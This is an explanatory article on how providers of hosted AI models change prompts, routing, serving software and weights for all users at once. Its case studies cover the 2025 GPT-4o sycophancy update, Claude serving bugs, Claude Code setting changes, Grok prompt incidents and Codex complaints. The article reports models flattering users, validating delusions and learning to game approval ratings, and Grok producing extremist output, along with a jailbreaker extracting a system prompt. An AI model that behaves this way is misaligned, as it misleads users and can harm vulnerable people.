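# Central updates to hosted AI models: how one change fixes or breaks the service for every user

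## What a provider can change in a hosted model

A hosted AI model, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, runs on servers that its provider controls, and users reach it over the internet. The provider is the organisation that serves the model and decides when it changes. Because every question goes to the provider's servers, the provider can change the service for all users at once, without anyone installing anything. A repair or a fault can reach everyone this way within hours.

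Each of these services runs on a model whose weights, usually many billions of numbers, determine how it responds. The developer sets these weights through training. Its programs repeatedly run examples through the model, measure how far each output is from the desired one, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the difference. The weights stay fixed once training stops, so conversations with users do not change them. A provider may later train on what users wrote, but that produces a new set of weights, which the provider then has to put into service.

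### Who holds the copy

The weights of a hosted model are a file held only by the provider and, sometimes, a cloud company that serves the model under contract. The provider decides when to replace the file. A user who dislikes the new version can complain or leave, but cannot keep using the old one. A deployer, meaning an organisation that builds a product or process on a provider's model, has a little more control because it can often request a dated version by name until the provider retires it.

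Open weights are model weights that a developer publishes for download, so that anyone can run and alter their own copy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is one such model. A hospital that downloads it decides when to replace its copy and can decline every later version. The hospital is also responsible for fixing its copy, because the publisher has no access to the hospital's machines.

Many people use open-weight models through a host instead of downloading them. Companies such as Together AI and Groq run gpt-oss-120b on their own servers and sell access to it, and they decide when the copy their customers use changes. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine AI developers and seven such hosts disclose about changes after release. It found that Together AI runs the gpt-oss-120b weights in a compressed number format called MXFP4, while Groq does not disclose the precision it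 uses. Customers of different hosts can therefore get slightly different behaviour from the same open model, and only the hosts could explain why.

### From the question to the answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets. The provider can change six layers between the question and the answer. The order below is approximate, because providers arrange these layers differently and publish little about how they do it.

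The app first collects the typed words, adds the earlier conversation and perhaps some saved facts about the user, attaches settings such as how long the model should reason before it answers, and sends everything to the provider. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that on 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in its programming tool Claude Code from high to medium, because the interface seemed to freeze while the model worked through long problems. The model's weights stayed the same. Developers who reached the model through the API, the interface that lets one program call another directly, noticed nothing because only the product had changed. A provider can switch a default like this in a day, but Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives 20 April as the date by which the company had resolved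 this and two other faults.

The provider also chooses which model answers a question. A large provider runs several models side by side, some cheap and fast and others slower and more capable, and picks among them by a rule. The rule may depend on what the user pays, how hard the question looks, or how busy the servers are. Google changed such a rule on 9 October 2026, when free Gemini accounts lost two models, Flash and Pro, and kept only a third, Flash-Lite. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reported the change and added that Google's help pages gave no reason for it. A free user who had been putting medical questions to Pro got a different model from that day on, although the models themselves had not changed. The provider can make such a change on any date it picks. Something similar can happen to deployers who request a model by an alias, a name that the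 provider may point to a newer version at any time.

The question may then pass through safety classifiers. These are separate programs, usually much smaller than the main model, that score a question or draft answer for dangers such as self-harm or instructions for a weapon, and block it if the score exceeds a threshold. A strict enough threshold could block a harmless question about two medicines. Here too, the company that serves the model can matter more than the one that made it. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's GPT-5 models by default, while OpenAI's own API has no such filter. Few timings for classifier changes are public. Changing the threshold should take about as long as editing a text file, but retraining and testing a classifier probably takes days or weeks.

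The provider places the system prompt, its standing instructions for every conversation, before the user's words. The instructions are ordinary sentences, and one might tell the model to recommend a pharmacist whenever a question concerns two drugs together. The provider may also attach search results at about the same point, or give the model access to other tools. Changing a system prompt requires no training and can take only hours. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a change, made late on a Sunday night after an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o, a model then in ChatGPT, too eager to please.

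All this text goes to the serving software, the programs and hardware settings that use the weights to produce answers. The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and sends them to a machine that has the weights in memory. The machine calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again until the answer is complete. Faults can occur at each of these steps even when the weights haven't changed. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes three that Anthropic had at once in August and September 2025. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the software picked worse tokens more often than it should have.

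The time needed to change serving software depends mostly on whether anyone knows what is wrong. Willison (2025) quoted Anthropic's notice that one fault had affected some requests to two of its models from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic's public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), records on 12 September that engineers had found the root causes and mitigated each one. Such a change can reasonably be expected to take days to weeks, and most of that time is spent finding the cause.

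Finally, a provider can change the model's weights. It usually does this by repeating post-training, the later stage of training, without redoing the long and costly first stage. OpenAI has said that its engineers start from a pre-trained model and train it further on ideal answers written by people or other models. Then they have the model write answers, score those with reward signals for correctness, safety and whether users like them, and adjust the weights towards answers that score well. They test many small adjustments separately and combine them into one updated model, which they evaluate again before launch. In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, the company released five major updates of this sort, or one every two to three months on average. Putting new weights into service is much faster. The April 2025 release took two days, and restoring the earlier weights took about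 one.

A provider can fix a fault in a different layer from the one that caused it. The fault in GPT-4o was in the weights, but OpenAI first rewrote the prompt because that was the layer it could change the same night. A faulty prompt, filter or setting downstream can also undo careful work on the weights. Abraham and Bucknall similarly criticize current AI rules for focusing mainly on the weights, when many of the changes users notice happen in the parts around them.

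### Update, rollback, withdrawal and recall

An update is any change a provider makes to one of these layers for existing users. Some updates come with a version number and an announcement. Others are silent, meaning that no public record links the change in behaviour to a named version and date.

A rollback returns all users to an earlier version after a faulty change. It works only if the provider has kept that version usable and has enough machines to serve it. Even then it takes time, because moving an entire service at once can cause new problems, the reason OpenAI gave for spreading its rollback over about 24 hours. Rewriting a system prompt to reduce a fault is another update rather than a rollback, and it can also go wrong.

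Withdrawal ends the supply of a model or product. When a hosted model is withdrawn, requests to it stop working, though not always everywhere on the same day. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service Bedrock listed the model until 10 September, 143 days longer by Abraham and Bucknall's count. Withdrawing an open-weight model only removes the download, and copies that people already have keep working.

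A recall means getting back, disabling or repairing copies that users already have. For vehicles, it is a legal duty to remedy a safety defect. The provider of a hosted model has little to recall, since its users hold no copy of the weights and a rollback achieves the same result. A publisher of open weights may badly want a recall but has no way to carry one out.

### How many people one change reaches

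The services that work this way are now very large. OpenAI reported a collective audience of 1.2 billion weekly users at its developer conference on 29 September 2026 (*DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026). On 28 October, Google's parent company Alphabet said that the Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users, a figure reported by both Rijo and Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Rijo gives the number a year earlier as 650 million. The two companies' totals can't be added together, because OpenAI counts users by the week and Alphabet by the month, and many people presumably use both. A fault that affected one in a thousand of OpenAI's weekly users would affect 1.2 million people.

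Not every change affects every user. New weights for Gemini's Pro model would not have affected a free user after 9 October, whereas a faulty update to the app might have affected everyone who opened it. The totals also leave out people who use a model inside another company's product and may not know whose model it is. That traffic is also large. Rijo reports that outside software and other direct users of Google's models were sending nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through its APIs in the third quarter of 2026, 40% more than three months earlier.

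A provider can quickly repair the service for everyone, but it can also harm everyone at once. When is a centrally updated service safer than many separate copies whose owners each decide what to install?

The main argument for central updates is that they make faults easier to repair. Every model is released with faults that its makers did not find, so it matters how fast a fix arrives and how many people it misses. The provider of a hosted model can fix a fault once for all users, including those who never noticed it. When OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in April 2025, for example, ChatGPT users did not have to do anything to get it. When people run their own copies, each owner has to hear about the fault, then obtain, check and install the fix, and an owner who does none of this keeps the fault. A provider also receives complaints from all its users, so it may notice a rare problem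 that no single owner of a copy would see often enough to recognise.

The argument for many separate copies is that they limit the harm from mistakes. A bad update to a hosted model can reach every user before anyone knows it is bad, and users cannot decline it. Testing does not remove this danger, as the GPT-4o update showed. It had done well both in OpenAI's own evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. When people keep their own copies, a bad version harms only those who have installed it, and cautious owners can keep using a version they know while they see what happens to the others. Separate copies also limit how far the effects of one company's poor judgement, its commercial interests or outside pressure on it can spread.

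## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users. When a Fortune reporter asked it for comments on an outline, it called her material "absolutely pivotal" and praised her "great instincts" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*). More seriously, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, according to OpenAI.

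This behaviour is usually called sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. A sycophantic model tells a user that a false belief is true or a poor plan is good because the user seems to want to hear it.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short statement published just after the rollback. Neither that statement nor the longer account of 2 May gives the number of people who used the faulty version.

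### How the training produced flattery

The fault came from the reward signals used in post-training. A reward signal is any method of turning an answer into a number. One might check whether a sum is right, while another might predict which of two answers a human rater would prefer. Training needs a single score for each answer, so engineers weight the signals by importance and add them up. None of the signals measures exactly what the engineers want, and OpenAI says of its own signals that "each one has its quirks".

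The April update combined several changes, intended partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people often click right after reading, before they can know whether the advice was good, and OpenAI found that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. The company's first statement attributed the mistake to too much focus on short-term feedback.

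This example and its numbers are invented. A user asks whether to put their savings into a café and attaches a business plan that leaves out the rent. A candid answer opens with the missing rent, while a flattering one praises the user's vision and mentions the rent only in its last line. The existing reward signals together score the candid answer 0.8 for quality and the flattering one 0.5. The new approval signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, scores the candid answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9.

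On quality alone, the candid answer wins easily. If the engineers let approval count for 30% of the total, it still wins:

- Candid: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68
- Flattering: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.62

At 40%, the approval signal alone would reverse the order, with 0.66 for the flattering answer and 0.64 for the candid one. But suppose the engineers keep it at 30%, test that change alone and see nothing wrong. Another team then lets answers draw on saved facts about the user. The flattering answer makes more use of these facts, which raises its quality score from 0.5 to 0.6. That change also looks harmless when tested alone, but when both go into the same update, the flattering answer scores higher than the candid one.

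| Changes in the update (invented figures) | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Approval counts for 30% | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Answers use saved facts | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Training repeats the comparison over a great many answers, so even a lead of 0.01, if consistent, can teach the model to regularly give the favored kind of answer. The quality signal in the example was still present but counted for less.

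OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4o is roughly that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the company's primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and its account describes no experiment that separates the effects of the changes. The role of memory is especially uncertain, because OpenAI had seen saved facts about a user make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that they did so broadly.

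### What each check showed

OpenAI put the new version through several kinds of check before release.

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on stored questions without real users, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. The company's researchers were studying related problems, such as models that mirror their users and users who come to rely on them emotionally, but that research was not yet part of the release process.

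The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users and also covered high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. A user who is told that a bad business plan is brilliant is not malicious and may not have asked anything that sounds dangerous. OpenAI was extending its tests to other misbehaviour, such as deception, but had used those results more to track progress than to block launches.

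OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and how much people used the service. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. This evidence was weaker than it looked because the ratings had also been used in training. A model trained to earn thumbs-up will do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are good. A larger trial with the same measures would probably have given the same wrong result with more statistical confidence.

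The people who tested the model by hand came closest to finding the fault. In these sessions, which OpenAI's staff call "vibe checks", experienced model designers talk to a new version at length and judge whether it behaves as the Model Spec intends. Some worried about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, though the company had discussed the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time.

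A New York Times investigation describes a clearer warning. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, OpenAI called the new version "HH" internally, and it won the A/B tests because users came back more often. The Model Behavior team, which handled ChatGPT's tone, found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management released it anyway. The two accounts agree that staff had doubts and that OpenAI put user metrics first, but differ on whether staff had named the problem. The difference matters because a vague unease would mean OpenAI lacked a measurement, while an explicit warning about sycophancy would mean it had the finding and chose not to act on it. Neither account reproduces the testers' notes, so it is unclear which happened.

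OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few subjective objections. It launched the update, and later called this "the wrong call". The decision was harder at the time than it looks now. Some tester probably dislikes something about most new versions, and a company that stopped for every objection would release very little. But this update was mainly meant to improve ChatGPT's personality, so users would have lost little by waiting another week. Willison thought the biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over behavioural faults even when the metrics look good.

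### From release to rollback

OpenAI spent the weekend after the release watching early usage and reading feedback. Meanwhile, users posted many examples of the model's flattery on social media. They had little other information about the update, because OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and had not announced it, and the release notes contained little about what was different.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
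| --- | --- |
| Thursday 24 April | Began the release |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was misbehaving; changed the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | Published its detailed account |

The fully released update therefore ran for about two days before OpenAI began correcting it, and for another day or two before the rollback was complete. OpenAI says it intended the new prompt to reduce much of the harm quickly, but its account includes no measurement of how well the prompt worked.

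The prompt's wording is known only second-hand. A hacker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked ChatGPT into revealing it before and after the correction. In the version Goldman quotes, the earlier prompt told the model to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking". The later one told it to be direct and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". A model can misquote its own instructions, so this is weak evidence. If the text is accurate, the old prompt encouraged the same kind of behavior as the new training.

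### The version that came back

The rollback returned users to an earlier GPT-4o, which OpenAI described as more balanced. The Decoder identifies this as the March version and reports that it also had sycophancy issues. By March, a month before the faulty update, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had started receiving emails about conversations in which users felt understood as never before. The Times later found nearly 50 people who had suffered a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases suggest that GPT-4o's problems extended beyond a few days in April, though they do not establish that the chatbot caused the crises.

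Later measurements are consistent with this. *LLM Spirals of Delusion (2026)* compared models in ChatGPT's ordinary chat interface, using 14 prompts, in tests from around October 2025. GPT-5 averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn of conversation. GPT-4o, its predecessor, averaged more and pushed back less often. OpenAI may have altered GPT-4o between April and October, so these results may not apply to the exact version it restored.

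The same study gives a reason for caution about any single measurement. Its researchers repeated a test of GPT-5 through the API about two months after another group had run it, and the balance between good and bad behaviour had reversed. GPT-4o's results stayed roughly the same.

Many other models were also sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions (2026)* compared a range of models with a baseline that averaged GPT-4o and the later GPT-5.2. About 65% of the models were less sycophantic than this baseline, and the rest were no better. Every model gave users more considerations in favour of their views than against them.

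### The lawsuits

The lawsuits over GPT-4o concern the whole product, not just the version OpenAI withdrew in April. The claims below are allegations unless otherwise noted.

The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who took his own life after conversations with ChatGPT, brought one of the best-known cases. They are suing OpenAI for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which can make the manufacturer of a defective product liable even if it was not careless. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that the family alleges ChatGPT had become his "confidant and therapist". They also say OpenAI could detect and stop such conversations, as it does with requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to.

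In *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*, Batt and Dinçer (2025) count seven more product liability suits filed that month. In December the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman from Connecticut, sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. Police said her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in early August. According to Fortune (2025), the estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at his mother. The deaths came more than three months after the rollback, so he cannot still have been using the April update.

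Most of the private cases are now before one court. In February 2026, San Francisco judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate 12 of them and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Coordination lets a single court handle questions the cases share. One is whether GPT-4o was a defective product, according to the *Case Update* from Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs. By 1 December, 33 cases had been coordinated, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

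A separate federal suit over the Soelberg killing is also going ahead. OpenAI argued that the suit was too similar to the state case, but a federal judge disagreed and let both run at once, as Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports. This ruling and the coordination order settle where and when the courts will hear the claims, but not whether GPT-4o was defective or caused anyone's death.

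On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI, which Florida had already sued in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states' main charge is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. The states also cite the sycophancy of some OpenAI models as evidence that the company was manipulating users to keep them engaged and dependent. Beyond GPT-4o, the suits cover children's data and AI agents that commit computer crimes.

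At the start of December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families still waiting to learn whether the law could hold the company responsible. OpenAI's own account of the April update may help the plaintiffs, because in it the company concedes that it launched a model despite its testers' doubts. The account helps less with harm that happened before or after that version was in service. For those periods the plaintiffs would need to show that the ordinary GPT-4o was at fault, and that it made a difference to a person who may already have been ill.

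### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Sycophancy persists in newer models. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in conversations in which another model played a user who pressed for a preferred answer over five messages. In their running example, a team lead insists that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The tested model fails if it gives in without new evidence. An automated judge scored 390 such scenarios for sycophancy.

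With a basic system prompt, the eight models failed from 26% (Grok 4.6) to 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the scenarios, and five of them failed about half or more. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra failed 27%. Ordinary conversations probably produce fewer failures, because the researchers invented the scenarios and favoured ones that another model had already failed. About 94% of the failures came after the model's first reply, so tests that ask only one question would miss most of them.

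There is little sign that sycophancy is steadily declining. *The Granularity Gap (2026)* compared three generations of Google's Gemini and found that the average sycophancy score rose from 1.43 in version 2.0 to 1.83 in version 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in version 3.0. The rise was small by the usual statistical standards but very unlikely to be chance. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* likewise found no significant trend across models released since 2024. More reassuringly, it found that chatbots deliberately made more sycophantic did not polarise their users' choices. But this is an average, and could hide a serious effect on a few vulnerable users, like those at the centre of the lawsuits.

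Sycophancy is hard to fix partly because many people like an agreeable model. The Decoder reports that OpenAI brought back a warmer tone in October 2025 because users missed the friendliness of GPT-4o. Training is not an easy fix either. Pulipaka and colleagues note that models can pick up sycophancy even from carefully filtered training data. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman that a model trained not to flatter might instead learn to avoid only obvious flattery.

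When Pulipaka and colleagues used a system prompt to tell the models to put accuracy first, GPT-6-Astra's sycophancy failure rate fell from 27% to 3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64% to 7%. The models also became colder. In a separate set of 110 scenarios, which tested whether a model acknowledged what users had said about their feelings and circumstances, GPT-6-Astra's failure rate rose from 1% to 16% and Gemini's from 5% to 42%. A longer prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth avoided most of this loss of warmth in the four models they tried it on. It cut GPT-6-Astra's sycophancy failure rate to 8% without making the model colder. However, the researchers had tuned that prompt by hand against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

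## Faults from prompts, settings and serving software

OpenAI had to restore the earlier weights to undo the GPT-4o update. A hosted model can also get worse with its weights unchanged, through a fault in its prompts, settings or serving software. Outsiders can rarely inspect these, so most of the evidence comes from the providers' own accounts.

### Serving software: three bugs in Claude

Anthropic serves Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. It wants users to get the same quality from all of them, so its engineers have to check each change on every platform. The three faults mentioned earlier got past these checks within weeks of each other in August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is the fullest source on them.

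The longest-lasting fault was a routing error. From 5 August, some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming feature, a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of one million tokens. Short requests sent to these servers got worse answers. At first, only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread the load, which unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted.

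About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. Even a low error rate can affect many users. Someone who sends 50 independent requests, each with a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, has about a one in three chance of having at least one misrouted. But the requests were not independent, because Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. One user could therefore get poor answers for a whole conversation while a colleague saw nothing wrong.

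On 25 August Anthropic also put a faulty configuration on its TPU servers. A change meant to speed them up sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. Some people who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of their answers.

The hardest fault to find was in the step that picks the next token. To keep nonsense out of the answer, the serving software keeps only the most likely tokens, enough to make up 99% or 99.9% of the total probability, and picks among them at random. This requires ranking the tokens, which is awkward because Anthropic splits each model across dozens of chips and calculates the probabilities in different places. The TPU servers therefore used a shortcut called approximate top-k, which finds the most likely tokens quickly but may make mistakes among the least likely, where they hardly matter.

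In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most likely token. They added a workaround and later traced the problem to mismatched number formats. The model calculated probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits. Different parts of the software could then rank different tokens first. On 26 August 2025, the engineers released code that dealt with the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. However, the workaround had also been hiding a separate fault. The shortcut the software used to find the most likely tokens could return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together).

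Suppose a user asks for the capital of France and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 97%. If the software drops "Paris" from the list, it has to pick from answers that share the remaining 3%, and the result will probably be wrong however good the weights are. The fault was also intermittent. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and even switching on a debugging tool could change the result. Anthropic eventually replaced the shortcut with an exact ranking and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

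### Why Anthropic took weeks to find them

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late in the month. The early complaints looked like ordinary variation in feedback, and Willison (2025) noted at the time that complaints about a model getting worse often turn out to be unfounded.

Suppose, as an invented example, that users mark 5% of normal answers and 25% of misrouted ones as bad. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall share of bad marks rises from 5% to 5.16%, a rise too small to notice. If 16% are misrouted, it rises to 8.2%.

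Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety evaluations and tries changes on a small group first, but its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those users had not submitted as feedback. Three faults produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints were hard to trace to a single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately connect the increase with the load-balancing change.

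Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), noted an apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check single pieces of code. He thought Anthropic was relying on broad evaluations instead. His criticism seems fair for the compiler fault, since a unit test could check that the ranking always keeps the most likely token. However, the fault came and went with the batch size, so such a test might have missed it.

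### App and settings: Claude Code in spring 2026

After another run of complaints, Anthropic reported on 23 April 2026 that three changes had worsened Claude Code and two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork. The API was unaffected.

The earliest change lowered the default reasoning effort for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 from 4 March to 7 April. Anthropic made the change deliberately and told users about it in the product. In its tests, medium effort made the model slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic first tried to make the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and after more complaints it reversed the change.

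Anthropic has repeatedly said that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is literally true here, because the model was the same and users could switch back. But most people get the default, and the company knew that this one reduced quality to some extent. It also denied that it had been less than open, telling Fortune (2026) that the problems "had specific technical causes that we documented in full".

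The second change, made on 26 March, contained an ordinary bug. With each request, Claude Code sends the conversation so far, including the model's earlier reasoning. Anthropic caches recently processed text to avoid processing it again, and clears the cache when a session has been idle for a while. Engineers wanted Claude Code to drop the old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, so that there would be less text to reprocess. The bug made it drop the old reasoning on every later turn as well, keeping only the most recent block. Claude would continue editing files with no record of why it had started. Users found it forgetful and repetitive, and it chose odd tools. Because the history kept changing, Claude Code also could not reuse the cached text, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits unusually fast.

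This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's staff. It only appeared in sessions that had gone idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April. They later asked Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 to review the faulty code, with all the surrounding code they needed, and only Opus 4.7 found the bug.

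When Anthropic launched Opus 4.7 on 16 April, it added a line to Claude Code's system prompt because the new model was wordy. The line instructed the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and most final answers under 100. (A tool call is a request by the model to run a program or open a file.) Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with the line in place. They removed it on 20 April. The drop was small and the fault lasted only four days of the six-week run, so it is hard to say how much of the complaining it explains.

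Claude Code had an earlier, smaller fault that January. A member of its team told users on Hacker News that a problem had appeared on 26 January in the harness, the program that runs the model and its tools, and that the team had rolled it back on 28 January, as soon as they found it. Users were advised to update Claude Code because part of it runs on their own machines.

### System prompts: Grok in 2025

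Elon Musk's company xAI runs a chatbot called Grok, which answers posts on the social network X. In 2025, Grok had three public failures that xAI blamed on instructions rather than on the model.

In February, X users found a new instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". They could find it because xAI had made the prompt public, and the fault was easy to diagnose because it was written in plain English. According to Fortune (2025), xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin said the company reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out.

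At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X, according to xAI, quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). The change told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Grok then brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to all sorts of questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported that this stopped within a few hours, but that xAI took more than a day to explain it. The company said that someone had got around its review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), and promised checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review.

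Those checks did not prevent the failure in July, which came from a code update. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI changed a program that fed into the Grok bot, and the change restored a set of old instructions. Grok then praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI as saying that staff noticed the behaviour the next morning and that the update was live for 16 hours before they disabled the bot.

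One of the old instructions led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X, even extremist ones, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. GPT-4o's prompt reportedly had a similar line about matching the user's "vibe". xAI's explanation is probably at least partly right, since its fix was to remove the instructions. But an instruction to match people's tone produces antisemitism only in a model that can be prompted into it, so the weights may be part of the cause.

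### Routing: the launch of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025. A program called the autoswitcher sent each question to either a fast model or a slower one that reasons before answering. The next day Altman wrote that the autoswitcher had been broken for "a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result (quoted in Willison, 2025). Presumably many hard questions had gone to the fast model.

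OpenAI also adjusted the point at which the switcher treats a question as hard, and promised to show users more clearly which model was answering. Without that information, a user who got a bad answer could not tell whether the stronger model had failed or had never received the question. The problem was worse because people were trying GPT-5 for the first time and had no earlier experience of it for comparison. According to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025), the long build-up to the launch had also made disappointment more likely.

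### Codex and complaints with no single cause

OpenAI's programming tool Codex drew complaints like those about Claude Code after a new model, GPT-5-Codex, came out on 15 September 2025. Usage figures showed nothing wrong, but Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex and goes by Tibo, had a team spend a week testing hypotheses. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found several small faults but no large one that would explain a steady decline.

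Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so the team removed it. In fewer than 0.25% of sessions, a bug in the software that restricts which tokens the model may pick had made the model switch languages mid-answer. Results also got worse partly because of how people used Codex. When a conversation nearly fills the context window, Codex has the model summarise it and start again from the summary. This was happening in more sessions, and tests confirmed that accuracy fell each time. So users could be right that their results had got worse even where OpenAI had not broken anything.

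OpenAI's team also missed a separate fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the user johnzfitch traced it to security code that ran each time the Codex command-line tool started. The code had been in the tool since 1 October, a month before OpenAI published its findings. He reported the cause on 8 January 2026, with benchmarks and steps to reproduce the fault, and says OpenAI fixed it the next day.

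Similar episodes continued in 2026. On 15 May OpenAI acknowledged reports that GPT-5.5 was doing worse in Codex. Editor J's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* reports that by the next morning Sottiaux said the team had fixed two issues that could explain about 48 hours of trouble, but that OpenAI never said what they were. On 12 September Sottiaux announced fixes for several defects behind complaints about the Astra model, after his team had confirmed the defects by working with some affected users, according to Sina's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026).

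### How much of the traffic a fault reaches

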